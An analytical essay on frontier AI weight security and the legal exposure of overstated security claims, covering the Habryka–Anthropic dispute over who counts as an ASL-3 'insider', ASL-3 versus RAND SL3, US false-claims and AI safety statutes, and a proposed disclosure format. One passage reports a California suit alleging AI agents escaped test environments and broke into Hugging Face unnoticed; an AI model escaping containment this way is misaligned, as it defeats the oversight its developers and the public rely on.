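The second and fourth steps are inferences. For the second, Habryka inferred where the weights were from the regions where customers could buy access. For the fourth, he relied partly on a paper in which Anthropic described how to run a model so that the machine's operator can't read it. He wrote that data centres did not take most of these measures as standard, and he took the paper's framing and timing to indicate that Anthropic's own hosts did not fully comply either.

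Habryka did not expect such a theft soon. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable espionage team at about 50 per cent, and the chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 per cent. Max Hodak objected on Twitter that stealing from a customer would be a felony and that Microsoft would lose far more than it could gain. Habryka replied that Volkswagen had committed fraud over its emissions with less to gain. His stronger point was that Anthropic had listed attackers by type and had not limited its promise to those likely to try. He didn't think the hosting arrangements were especially reckless, but wrote that he cared about "the RSP meaning anything at all", referring to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

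### Two replies from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments and that "cloud environments are no different". He wrote that Anthropic had made no exceptions, and that he would agree it was in violation if it had. He could not discuss particular partnerships. His reply is consistent with the launch report, which requires partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and logs of who did what.

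Habryka then asked whether Clinton was confident that no host could extract the weights even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the 14 May update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, wrote in the thread that the threat was "out of scope for our RSP" and that this was a separate point from Clinton's.

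The two replies are compatible. A cloud provider can apply every required control to outsiders and its own technicians, even if the promise does not cover executives who could order staff to bypass those controls. But a customer who had read only Clinton's first reply would probably have concluded that the host could not take the weights, which Anthropic was not claiming.

Another commenter defended the hosts on technical grounds, arguing that well-built cloud systems stop even privileged staff from reading customers' data. Amazon's Nitro system gives its operators no such access, and the security firm NCC Group had examined it and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to the hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. The NCC Group review is some evidence for the commenter's argument, and it is the only independent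 test that anyone in the exchange cited. But it covers only one provider's system, and the commenter was using Amazon as an example of good practice, not reporting where Claude runs.

### Who is an insider?

Karnofsky included people outside Anthropic among the "insiders" and pointed to a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Habryka had taken the word to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. He estimated that a broad reading would put 2,000 to 3,000 people out of scope, while he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he didn't think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights.

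That reply changed the argument, because the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", not to the weights themselves. A technician who services a server has access to the system, even without authorisation to see what is on it. Karnofsky then wrote that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights, and that he had asked around but was still not sure why the footnote was worded that way.

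Suppose each person below tries to steal the weights on behalf of a company's espionage team. Whether the ASL-3 standard covers the attempt depends on how the standard is interpreted.

| Would-be thief | Insiders are Anthropic's own people | Insiders include anyone with access to the machines | Insiders with authorised access to the weights are excluded, wherever they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer who can request the weights | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
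| Cloud employee or executive who can reach the servers but has no authorisation for the weights | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Cloud employee with authorised access to the weights | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The first reading is Habryka's, and Karnofsky said he had the last one in mind. The two agree on the middle row, where Habryka's argument applies to most of the people he was worried about. Their remaining disagreement there is factual, about how hard it would be for people who could log in to the same machines without authorisation to get the weights out. Karnofsky guessed it would be quite difficult, though he was "not personally confident of that". Habryka thought a mildly sophisticated team could do it.

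Habryka has the better case on the wording. The footnote is attached to the phrase "internal employees", and the standard covers third-party environments under a separate heading. He was only about 75 per cent confident that a neutral judge would agree with him.

Anthropic's reading makes practical sense. People with legitimate access are hard to defend against for the same reasons no matter who employs them, and companies have their own motives to vet them and limit their number. Karnofsky added that his main concern at this level of capability was terrorists acting alone or in small groups. Keeping out most opportunistic attackers would contain that threat, and a theft by Microsoft's management would barely add to it.

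Anthropic also had a defence that neither employee used in public. The standard excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and are capable of novel attacks. Habryka dismissed this exclusion because the theft he described would not need a novel attack, and because too many other organisations were as capable as Amazon and Google for them all to be among the ten. But the exclusion depends on what a group can do, not on the method it would use, and three of the largest technology companies could plausibly be among the ten. Anthropic has not named the groups.

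### What would settle it

Anthropic could settle the definition by stating in one sentence whether employees and executives of hosting companies count as insiders. Habryka suggested an explicit exception for the large cloud providers, or a different word for the people the policy excludes. Karnofsky said he would argue for a clarification or revision in the next version.

A useful record of the facts should already exist, because the standard required Anthropic to document how its models meet the criteria "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". An independent auditor could read that record for each host and report which groups of people it covers, without publishing details that would help a thief.

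An auditor could also test the fourth step of Habryka's argument. With the host's agreement, a team would try to extract dummy weights from a server of the kind that runs Claude, using physical access and whatever help a senior manager could arrange. A failed attempt would be good evidence for Anthropic, though not proof, since a better team might succeed. If the team extracted the weights in an afternoon, Anthropic could still argue that the threat was out of scope, but it could no longer suggest that the distinction made little difference.

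Anthropic's policy calls for a third party to check roughly once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. The current version limits the review's focus to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the review would not settle the dispute over whom the ASL-3 claim covers.

### ASL-3 is not SL3

The abbreviations ASL-3 and SL3 differ by one letter, and both standards are meant to stop criminals and corporate spies from stealing weights. Anthropic also describes its ASL-2 Security Standard as a system that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers", which closely resembles RAND's definition of SL2. A reader who noticed these similarities would expect the two scales to agree at level 3. The ASL-3 standard cites RAND's report, but only in a list of guidance that Anthropic will align with "where appropriate".

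| | ASL-3 Security Standard | RAND's SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Other uses of the label | "ASL-3" also covers safeguards against misuse, such as filters on dangerous answers | None; weight security only |
| Employees with access to the weights | Out of scope since 14 May 2025 | In scope |
| State attackers | In scope if their techniques are broad and untargeted | Mainly a matter for SL4 |
| Measures | Criteria with examples of expected controls | A benchmark list of measures |

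The biggest difference between ASL-3 and SL3 concerns insiders, since RAND defines SL3 partly by the ability to stop them. Anthropic could fully meet its ASL-3 standard and fall short of SL3. It might still have reached SL3, because a company can do more than it promises, but the ASL-3 announcement is not evidence that it has.

### The 2026 policy

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, separated what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the recommendations on its own, because if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the world might become less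 safe.

Version 3.4 of the policy separates recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own plans. For the industry, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could substitute for scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research. The recommendation depends on which attackers remain outside a credible system of rules. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses. For automated research, it plans ambitious security projects and intensive monitoring of its internal work. It is therefore accurate to say that Anthropic recommends roughly SL4, but not that it is committed to SL4.

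Some of the new wording bears directly on the dispute with Habryka. For models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of weapons, the industry recommendation calls for precautions against "opportunistic theft", which is close to what Karnofsky had said was enough. At the automated-research threshold, developers covered by a credible safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. If Google and Microsoft were in such a regime, the recommendation would explicitly exclude the attackers Habryka had in mind from the threats developers must guard against. At the same threshold, Anthropic recommends controls on insiders, including the chief executive. The tables that set out these measures do not define "insider" for the existing ASL-3 protections.

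Anthropic has also become more cautious about results. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic says it hopes and expects to remain highly protected against most attackers. It promises to maintain the rigour of its measures but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". The passage, dated 22 February 2026, was still in the roadmap on 19 October. No security team could honestly guarantee more about future attackers, but the caveat means that a customer should not cite ASL-3 as an assurance that any named group will fail.

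In an appendix to version 3.4, Anthropic says that it still uses the ASL terms for the protections on its existing models. It no longer uses them to define what future models will need, because it found specific lists of controls "overly rigid". Reports that it has retired the terms are therefore only partly right. Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, has an appendix on ASL-2 and ASL-3 protection levels, and the October roadmap still refers to "ASL-3 protections". A supplier can still use the label accurately for a current Claude model, but should not promise "ASL-4 security" for the next one as though Anthropic had a fixed standard of that name.

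The October roadmap adds goals for the physical security of data centres, which Anthropic says matter more as it builds its own. Staff in those buildings would count as Anthropic's insiders under any interpretation, but Habryka's question would still apply to the copies of Claude at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The company had also built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security practices, to see how much those practices would reduce productivity. It acknowledged that the prototype work "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls".

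## What the law does about overstated security claims

Government lawyers can compel a company to produce evidence, but Habryka could only ask for it when he argued with Anthropic's employees about the ASL-3 claim on a discussion site. The United States has no single law on overstated security claims, so which law applies depends mostly on who relied on the claim: an agency that paid for a product, another customer, an investor or the public.

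| Law | Who may sue | What they must prove | What the seller faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | The Justice Department, or a whistleblower on the government's behalf | A false request for government money, made knowingly, about something material to payment | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each request |
| FTC Act, section 5 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A claim likely to mislead reasonable customers on a point that matters to them; no intent needed | Usually an order about future conduct, sometimes refunds |
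| Securities fraud law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and, under some provisions, investors | A materially false or misleading statement; usually intent or recklessness, though the SEC can sometimes rely on negligence | Penalties, repayment of profits, bans on executives, damages |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | The attorney general, some other public lawyers, and people who lost money or property | For a deception claim, that the public was likely to be deceived | Court orders, repayment, and up to $2,500 per violation in public suits |
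| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the developer's safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The state attorney general | The same | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |

### Claims made to a government buyer

The LOGZONE and MORSECORP settlements over self-reported scores arose under the False Claims Act. In the act, a "claim" is a request for payment, such as an invoice. An overstatement on a website therefore doesn't violate the act by itself, but repeating it to an agency and then billing that agency can.

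A seller acts "knowingly" if it knows that what it tells the agency is false, deliberately avoids finding out, or recklessly disregards whether it is true. The government doesn't have to prove that the seller intended to defraud anyone. In *SuperValu* (2023), a case about pharmacy prices, the Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the seller actually believed at the time. A company that thought its product failed a standard can't defend itself with a more favorable interpretation that its lawyers found later.

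A falsehood is "material" if it has a natural tendency to influence payment or could influence it. The Supreme Court called this test demanding in *Escobar* (2016). If an agency pays in full despite knowing that the seller missed a requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. A false claim of FIPS validation would often be material, because agencies treat unvalidated encryption as plaintext. A false claim of SL3 is less certain to be material. RAND wrote its levels as advice, so the government would need to show that SL3 mattered to the purchase, most easily with a tender or contract that specified it.

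Suppose an agency pays an AI developer $2 million in 20 invoices and proves that the service was worthless to it without SL3 protection. The court would triple the loss to $6 million and add roughly $290,000 to $570,000 in penalties for the invoices, at 2025 rates. The loss would probably be smaller than $2 million, though, because the agency had the use of a working model.

The case of Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, is an example of how the act applies to a product. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* (2025), the company sold agencies machines with vulnerable software between February 2016 and September 2023. The department alleged that Illumina had neglected security in designing and maintaining the software, had not properly supported the staff responsible for security, and had falsely claimed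 that the software met standards including those of ISO and NIST.

The last allegation comes close to an "aligned with" claim. The settlement also covered the other allegations, so it is hard to say how much of the $9.8 million this one accounts for. The department's announcement doesn't name the standards or quote Illumina's wording. It also says nobody has determined liability. SC Media's *Illumina to pay $9.8M to resolve alleged cyber faults* reports that the company disputed the accusations and settled to avoid further expense and uncertainty.

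The case began when Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director, sued under the act's whistleblower provisions. She received $1.9 million. Insiders are especially useful in such cases because customers usually can't see whether a supplier follows a standard. An engineer at an AI company who knew that an agency had bought a model relying on a false claim about the security of its weights could sue in the same way.

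### Claims made to other customers

The FTC can act against a deceptive security claim made to a bank, a dentist or a member of the public. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, it looks at the impression the whole advertisement leaves on reasonable customers, so a literally true sentence can be deceptive. If a sentence has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one.

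Henry Schein Practice Solutions sold office software to dentists and advertised that it encrypted patient data. In a complaint announced in January 2016, the FTC alleged that the software used a weaker method than the Advanced Encryption Standard, which NIST recommends, and that the company knew this. The difference mattered because health-privacy rules excuse a dental practice from notifying patients about a stolen computer only if it had encrypted their data to a recognised standard. The company paid $250,000. Its software did scramble the data, so the case depended on what dentists would understand by "encryption".

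BetterHelp, an online counselling service, agreed in 2023 to pay $7.8 million, mainly over FTC allegations that it had shared customers' health information with advertisers such as Facebook. The FTC also objected to a seal on BetterHelp's website that referred to HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. It alleged that the seal implied that a government agency or other third party had reviewed the company's practices and found that they met the law, although none had. The seal stated nothing false, so this part of the complaint rested entirely on what it implied.

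Verkada sells internet-connected security cameras. In March 2021 an intruder gained access to its customers' cameras, including some in psychiatric hospitals and women's clinics. The FTC's 2024 complaint alleged that the company had failed to provide reasonable security and had misrepresented its compliance with HIPAA and with a transatlantic privacy framework. Verkada agreed to pay a $2.95 million penalty, but the penalty was for marketing e-mails that violated a different law. News reports that give only the amount can lead readers to think it was a penalty for false compliance claims.

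The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It first obtains an order, often for 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of the order. All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC had read their claims correctly. The cases are still a good guide to what the agency considers deceptive. An AI developer that puts a "RAND SL3" badge on its website before an outsider has assessed its security could face a complaint like the one over BetterHelp's seal.

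### SolarWinds and "follows the NIST Cybersecurity Framework"

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In December 2020 it disclosed that attackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, an attack known as SUNBURST. The SEC sued the company and Timothy Brown, its head of security, in October 2023. Much of the case concerned a "Security Statement" that SolarWinds had published on its website before the attack.

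Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the Motion to Dismiss Ruling in SEC v. SolarWinds* lists five subjects on which the SEC challenged the statement: access controls, passwords, the NIST framework, network monitoring and secure software development. The National Law Review, a legal news site, quotes the claim that SolarWinds "follows the NIST Cybersecurity Framework". The framework is voluntary guidance for describing and improving an organisation's security. It has no pass mark and NIST issues no certificate for it, so "follows" is nearly as vague as "aligned with".

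The Washington Legal Foundation (2024) describes internal assessments in which SolarWinds scored itself against the framework, from 0 to 5 in five areas. The SEC relied on the low scores. The National Law Review mentions an assessment that found substantial areas with few or no controls.

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case but let the fraud claims about the Security Statement go forward. At that stage, a judge must assume the alleged facts are true. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024) explains that the claims about every challenged part of the statement survived, including the NIST claim. But the judge analysed only the claims about access controls and passwords. He did not decide what a company promises when it says it follows the NIST framework, or whether SolarWinds' low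 scores made that claim false.

Some summaries make this point unclear. The National Law Review, for example, sets the NIST sentence beside the poor assessment and then reports that the court sustained the fraud claims, so a reader could conclude that the court had found the sentence misleading. Mondaq's *SEC v. SolarWinds Update* explains that SolarWinds' access controls and passwords had received poor marks in the NIST assessments and in internal audits. The judge treated the company's knowledge of those marks as support for the allegation that its "overall portrait" of its security was misleading. The scores thus helped the SEC challenge specific sentences about passwords and access, but the court did not find the vaguer sentence about NIST misleading.

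SolarWinds had a respectable argument on the NIST sentence. A company that regularly scores itself against a framework, finds gaps and plans repairs is using the framework much as NIST intended, even if its scores are low. But an investor who read the sentence on a page full of assurances about passwords and monitoring would probably have read it as the SEC did, to mean that the recommended protections were largely in place. The SEC never had to prove that reading at trial. In November 2025 it dropped the remaining claims against both defendants, who paid no penalty. The dismissal was with prejudice, so the SEC can't bring those claims again.

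The case is therefore a weak precedent for "aligned with", and one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts anyway. It is more useful on two other points. SolarWinds argued that it had written the Security Statement for customers, not investors, but the court rejected that argument, according to Jenner & Block. An AI developer's trust page can also become evidence in a securities case. The judge dismissed claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts in which SolarWinds had praised its security in general terms. Courts call such praise puffery, meaning that it is too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. "We take security seriously" is an example. "We are aligned with SL3" probably isn't puffery, because a reader can compare the company with the published document it refers to.

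The scores also give companies a reason to avoid honest self-assessment, because plaintiffs will later quote the resulting documents and a company that never checks has no bad scores to disclose. The False Claims Act partly corrects for this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Recklessness can also support a securities fraud claim, but it is usually harder to prove without an internal warning.

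### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) directly addresses what AI developers say about their safety. It was approved on 29 September 2025 and has been in force since 1 January 2026. The law applies to "frontier developers", who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places further duties on "large" ones, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

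California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The phrase most naturally means weights that the developer has not made public, which would include the weights behind a chatbot that anyone can use. The law doesn't set a security level or require developers to use RAND's scale.

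The same section bans two kinds of false or misleading statements. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about its "implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework". Neither ban applies to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

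That exception requires both good faith and reasonableness. A chief executive who sincerely believes that the company meets SL3, but has never asked the security team, acts in good faith but probably not reasonably. The attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone lost money or that the developer meant to deceive.

Claims about weight security will often fall under the first ban. The act defines catastrophic risk in terms of incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it includes risks from how a developer stores a model. A developer that describes its protections as a way to keep a dangerous model from terrorists is clearly talking about how it manages such risks. The ban might not cover a sales slide that describes the same protections as a way to keep a customer's specially trained model from competitors.

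*California § 22757.15* (California Legislature, 2025) sets a penalty for large developers of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and lets only the attorney general sue. Smaller frontier developers are also banned from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this section sets no penalty for them if they do. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. A $1 million penalty is small for a company with billions in revenue, but a finding that it misled the public could cost it much more in lost business.

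Large developers can also be penalised for breaking their own frameworks. If a developer promises that two people will approve every use of its weights, one unapproved use could be a violation. Google's clause that lets it judge other security "adequate" would be much harder to break. The law therefore gives developers a reason to write flexible frameworks, at least until customers or regulators demand more.

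The law's rules on changes and redactions may help expose overstated security claims. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. A revision like the one Anthropic made to its insider footnote in May 2025 would probably count as material. Developers may redact details to protect their security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. A prosecutor could then compare that text with what the company told the public.

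The law's incident reports, on the other hand, might not reveal a theft. Stolen weights count as a "critical safety incident" if the theft results in death or bodily injury, or if a catastrophic risk materialises. Under those definitions, a developer whose weights were stolen could have no duty to report the theft until somebody had used the model to cause harm.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while letting the government check what they say. A reader commenting on the online post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* objects that liability for misleading statements gives companies a reason not to talk about catastrophic risk at all. The worry is plausible for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary. But the law requires large developers to publish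 a framework and reports on new models, though they can keep both vague.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has yet enforced it.

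The New York State Senate's amended text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's bans and good-faith exception almost word for word. According to the National Law Review, an earlier version covered "knowingly" false or materially misleading statements and omissions in documents produced under the act. The amendment dropped "knowingly" and extended the ban beyond those documents, so an interview or a sales page could now count. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. As in California, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the act gives private parties no right to sue over violations.

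New York requires slightly more detail than California. A large developer's framework in New York must describe "in detail" how the developer handles weight security and the other required subjects, while in California it must describe only how the developer "approaches" them. A one-line promise of alignment with RAND would therefore be harder to defend in New York. New York's new oversight office can also require additional reports or publications, which might eventually include more exact statements about weights.

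### California's suit against OpenAI

California's first big case about an AI developer's safety assurances relies on older law. In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety.

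The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, when it had ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. The front page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. One possible reason is that the Unfair Competition Law has no equivalent of SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and that it covers conduct as well as statements. This case is mostly about conduct.

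OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The case concerns how OpenAI contained its agents, not whether thieves could copy its weights. But if a court decides what a company promises the public when it uses a phrase such as "secure research environment", lawyers will surely cite the decision in disputes about weight security.

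### Three sentences about SL3

Suppose an AI developer has a team that watches for insider threats and has hired outsiders to attack its systems. Any of 40 engineers can still copy the weights without a colleague's approval, and the head of security has warned management about this in writing. The company is choosing between three sentences to reassure a customer.

| Sentence | What would prove it false | What a customer may wrongly infer | The developer's best defence |
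|---|---|---|---|
| "We meet SL3" | A missing measure, if SL3 means RAND's benchmark; the company's own doubts, if it means the goal | That an outsider has checked | It meant the goal and sincerely believed it had reached it |
| "We are aligned with SL3" | Evidence that the company never compared itself with SL3, or departs from it even on its own reading | That the company meets SL3 | It meant RAND's principles, not the list |
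| "We are working towards SL3" | No real project, or one that management has cancelled | That SL3 is close, or that the company already meets SL2 | The sentence admits that the work is unfinished |

"We meet SL3" is the company's riskiest sentence. RAND's benchmark for SL3 calls for strict controls on who can use the weights, and the written warning shows that an important one is missing. If the company answers that it meant SL3's goal rather than the benchmark, a plaintiff has to argue about whether crime syndicates and insiders would probably fail to steal the weights, and experts may disagree about that. But the company can't easily claim it honestly believed they would fail after its own head of security said otherwise. In *Omnicare* (2015), a securities case, the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts that undercut its basis.

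If the claim says "aligned", a plaintiff first has to establish what the sentence means before proving that it is false. The company could answer, as Google does in its footnote, that it meant RAND's goals and principles. The 40 engineers would then be awkward for the developer but wouldn't settle the matter, because a company can aim at a principle while still being far from meeting it.

What a claim implies can still be grounds for legal action. If the customer's tender asked, "Do you meet SL3?", and the developer replied, "Our security is aligned with SL3", most people would take that as a yes. The FTC could argue that reasonable customers would too, and could support the argument with a survey, much as Google's researchers asked Chrome users what the padlock meant. If the customer was a federal agency, the Justice Department could argue that the developer had told a half-truth by mentioning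 SL3 and leaving out the known gap. The Supreme Court accepted in *Escobar* that half-truths of this kind can make a request for payment false. SB 53's ban on "misleading" statements also covers such half-truths, provided they are about catastrophic risk or the framework.

Google's footnote gives it the most protection when people read it. If a salesperson copies "aligned with SL3" onto a slide without the explanation, Google loses much of that protection because the customer sees only the label. The FTC has long held that small print doesn't cure a misleading headline.

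"We are working towards SL3" is the easiest of the three sentences to defend, because customers should expect unfinished work to lack some controls. But it does claim that a real effort exists now. If management had read the warning and decided never to require a second person's approval, a court could find the sentence misleading even if other security work continued. When investors sue, listed companies have some extra protection for forward-looking statements that carry meaningful warnings. That protection doesn't cover false statements about work already under way, and it doesn't apply when the SEC sues.

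## How to word a weight-security claim so that it cannot be stretched

A seller can safely say "Aligned with SL3" because readers can't tell exactly what would make it false. The format proposed here would require the seller to make commitments in eight fields, which break up the six questions that a complete security statement answers. No regulator, standards body or developer has adopted the format, though several of its parts already exist in other schemes.

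### One sentence rewritten

Take the developer from the legal example, where any of 40 engineers can copy the weights without a colleague's approval. Call the company Larkfield and its model Heron 2. Both are fictitious. Larkfield's website currently carries the sentence "Heron 2 is protected by security aligned with SL3." In the proposed format, Larkfield would have to write something like this:

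> On 1 October 2026 Larkfield assessed its own protection of the Heron 2 weights against the SL3 benchmark in RAND's 2024 report. The assessment covers Larkfield's own data centre and two sites run by a cloud provider. One measure is missing, because some engineers can copy the weights without a second person's approval. Larkfield believes that organised criminals, and employees without access to the weights, would probably fail to steal them. It makes no claim about employees with access, the cloud provider's staff or states. In August an outside firm attacked Larkfield's network over the internet for three weeks and did not reach the weights. That firm has not checked this statement. The statement expires on 1 October 2027, or earlier if Larkfield moves the weights to a new site or gives another group of people access to them.

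| Field | Larkfield's entry | What the field prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Heron 2 | Customers assuming that the next model has the same protection |
| Sites | One data centre of its own, two cloud sites | A well-guarded copy standing in for a badly guarded one |
| Exclusions | Employees with access, the cloud provider's staff | A later argument about who counts as an insider |
| Attacker | Organised criminals, employees without access | Readers supposing that "secure" includes states |
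| Goal or benchmark | RAND's SL3 benchmark of 2024 | Larkfield retreating to the goal when somebody finds a gap in the measures |
| Assessor and access | Larkfield itself; an outside firm tested the network only | The network test passing for a check of the whole statement |
| Result | One measure missing; theft by the named attackers judged unlikely | An aim passing for an achievement |
| Date and expiry | 1 October 2026 to 1 October 2027, or until a listed change | Customers relying on the statement after the weights have moved |

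The models field needs care because a developer rarely has just one model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list early versions, internal research models, versions tuned for one customer, and weights the developer has transferred to a customer's data centre. They point out that an auditor can assess the flagship product correctly and still miss a riskier copy elsewhere.

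The field should also specify that the claim is about weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up report on research ideas, renamed the weight levels WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from the levels for ideas. According to the report, a company might reasonably pursue level 4 for its weights and stay at level 2 for its ideas. If it then advertised "level 4 security", customers would not know that the research behind the model had much weaker protection.

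A cloud service's approval also doesn't show how secure the copy of the model used by the developer's own researchers is. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), notes that federal agencies can use models from OpenAI and Anthropic through government-approved cloud services. The developers can offer them this way without applying all the same controls to their own development environments.

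Real claims test the format better than an invented one. xAI's August 2025 claim would leave the exclusions field empty, and Google's recommendations would leave the result field empty. Anthropic's ASL-3 announcement would fill most of the fields, but Anthropic would have had to decide then whether its cloud hosts' staff counted as insiders.

The format doesn't stop a company from filling in a field badly, for example by naming "leading experts" as the assessor. Salespeople will also shorten the statement, because it takes up most of a slide. The company should supply its own short form, such as "Heron 2 weight-security statement 2026-1, self-assessed, one gap", so that readers can use the number to find the full text.

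### What to keep from thieves

The sentence about Larkfield's engineers is also the most useful one to a thief, because it identifies the employees worth bribing or hacking. This is a fair objection, and the one developers are most likely to raise.

Anthropic removes some details from the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. All full-time employees and the board can read the complete text, but customers can't judge what the missing passages contain. Brundage and colleagues suggest a remedy for audits, in which the company publishes a summary and the auditor attests that it is fair.

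Larkfield could therefore write publicly that "one measure on staff access is missing" and describe the gap only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. It could also keep secret where its servers are and how its alarms work. It should not hide that a measure is missing or which groups of people the claim excludes, because the claim would then look complete when it isn't. If even mentioning the gap in general terms seems too dangerous, Larkfield can fix the gap first and publish afterwards, but it would have to take down the old sentence about SL3 in the meantime.

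### Three words with fixed meanings

The first word of Larkfield's statement, or the first two, should come from a short list.

- *Planned* means that the developer intends to have the protection by a stated date and does not claim to have it now.
- *Self-assessed* means that the developer has compared its present protection with the named goal or benchmark and has published the result, including gaps.
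- *Independently verified* means that a named outsider with no stake in the developer has checked every field and agrees with it. The statement gives the outsider's access and says who paid.

"Independently verified" describes who checked a statement, so it could introduce a statement that reports five security gaps. Some readers will still take it to mean "verified as secure", so the result should always follow immediately, as in "independently verified, five gaps". NIST's fixed phrases for cryptographic modules are a precedent for such a list, and "FIPS compliant" shows why the list should use words whose official meaning people can guess.

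FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, recently changed its own labels. It concedes in *What's Changing in 2026* that it had reused terms designed for government systems and that this caused "significant confusion". It accepted no new submissions for "FedRAMP Ready", an old status that came before full approval, after 28 July 2026 (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026). "FedRAMP Certification" is now the single official label, as FedRAMP announced in a list of changes in May 2026.

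FedRAMP first considered several labels. Mondaq describes a proposal to use separate terms for different types of approval, in which "FedRAMP Certified" would have meant that a service had passed an assessment at one point in time. Elevate Consult, a consultancy, reports that FedRAMP then dropped a separate "Validated" label and decided to let buyers filter its public list instead. A single label is easier to remember, and it prevents sellers from exploiting differences between labels. But buyers apparently still needed the distinctions. On 21 October 2026, FedRAMP began publicly displaying pilot certifications so that buyers could tell them from full ones.

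FedRAMP also replaced its old categories with Classes A to D, and avoided numbers so that nobody would confuse them with the defense department's Impact Levels. The new route for providers that were "Ready" leads to Class A, the lowest class, but a buyer who thinks of school marks may assume it is the highest.

Weight security doesn't need another numbered level, because a buyer can already come across SL3, ASL-3, CMMC Level 3, FIPS 140 Level 3 and RAND's level 3 for research ideas, which all measure different things.

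### How the defense department defined "equivalent"

Some vague words are too useful to ban. If a defense contractor puts protected information with a cloud provider that lacks FedRAMP's own approval, the provider's security must be "equivalent" to the FedRAMP Moderate baseline. For years the Department of Defense explained "equivalent" only in informal answers to frequently asked questions. According to JD Supra's *DOD Issues Memo on FedRAMP Requirements for Defense Contractors*, those answers called for far less evidence than the department now expects.

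A department memo then gave the word a definition. Crowell & Moring's *No Longer Cloudy* (2024) sets out what a provider without FedRAMP approval has to do:

1. Have an assessor that FedRAMP recognises examine it against the Moderate baseline and find that it meets 100 per cent of the controls.
2. Show the contractor and the department its security plan, the assessor's plan and report, and any list of controls not yet fully in place.
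3. Close every item on that list.
4. Repeat the assessment every year.

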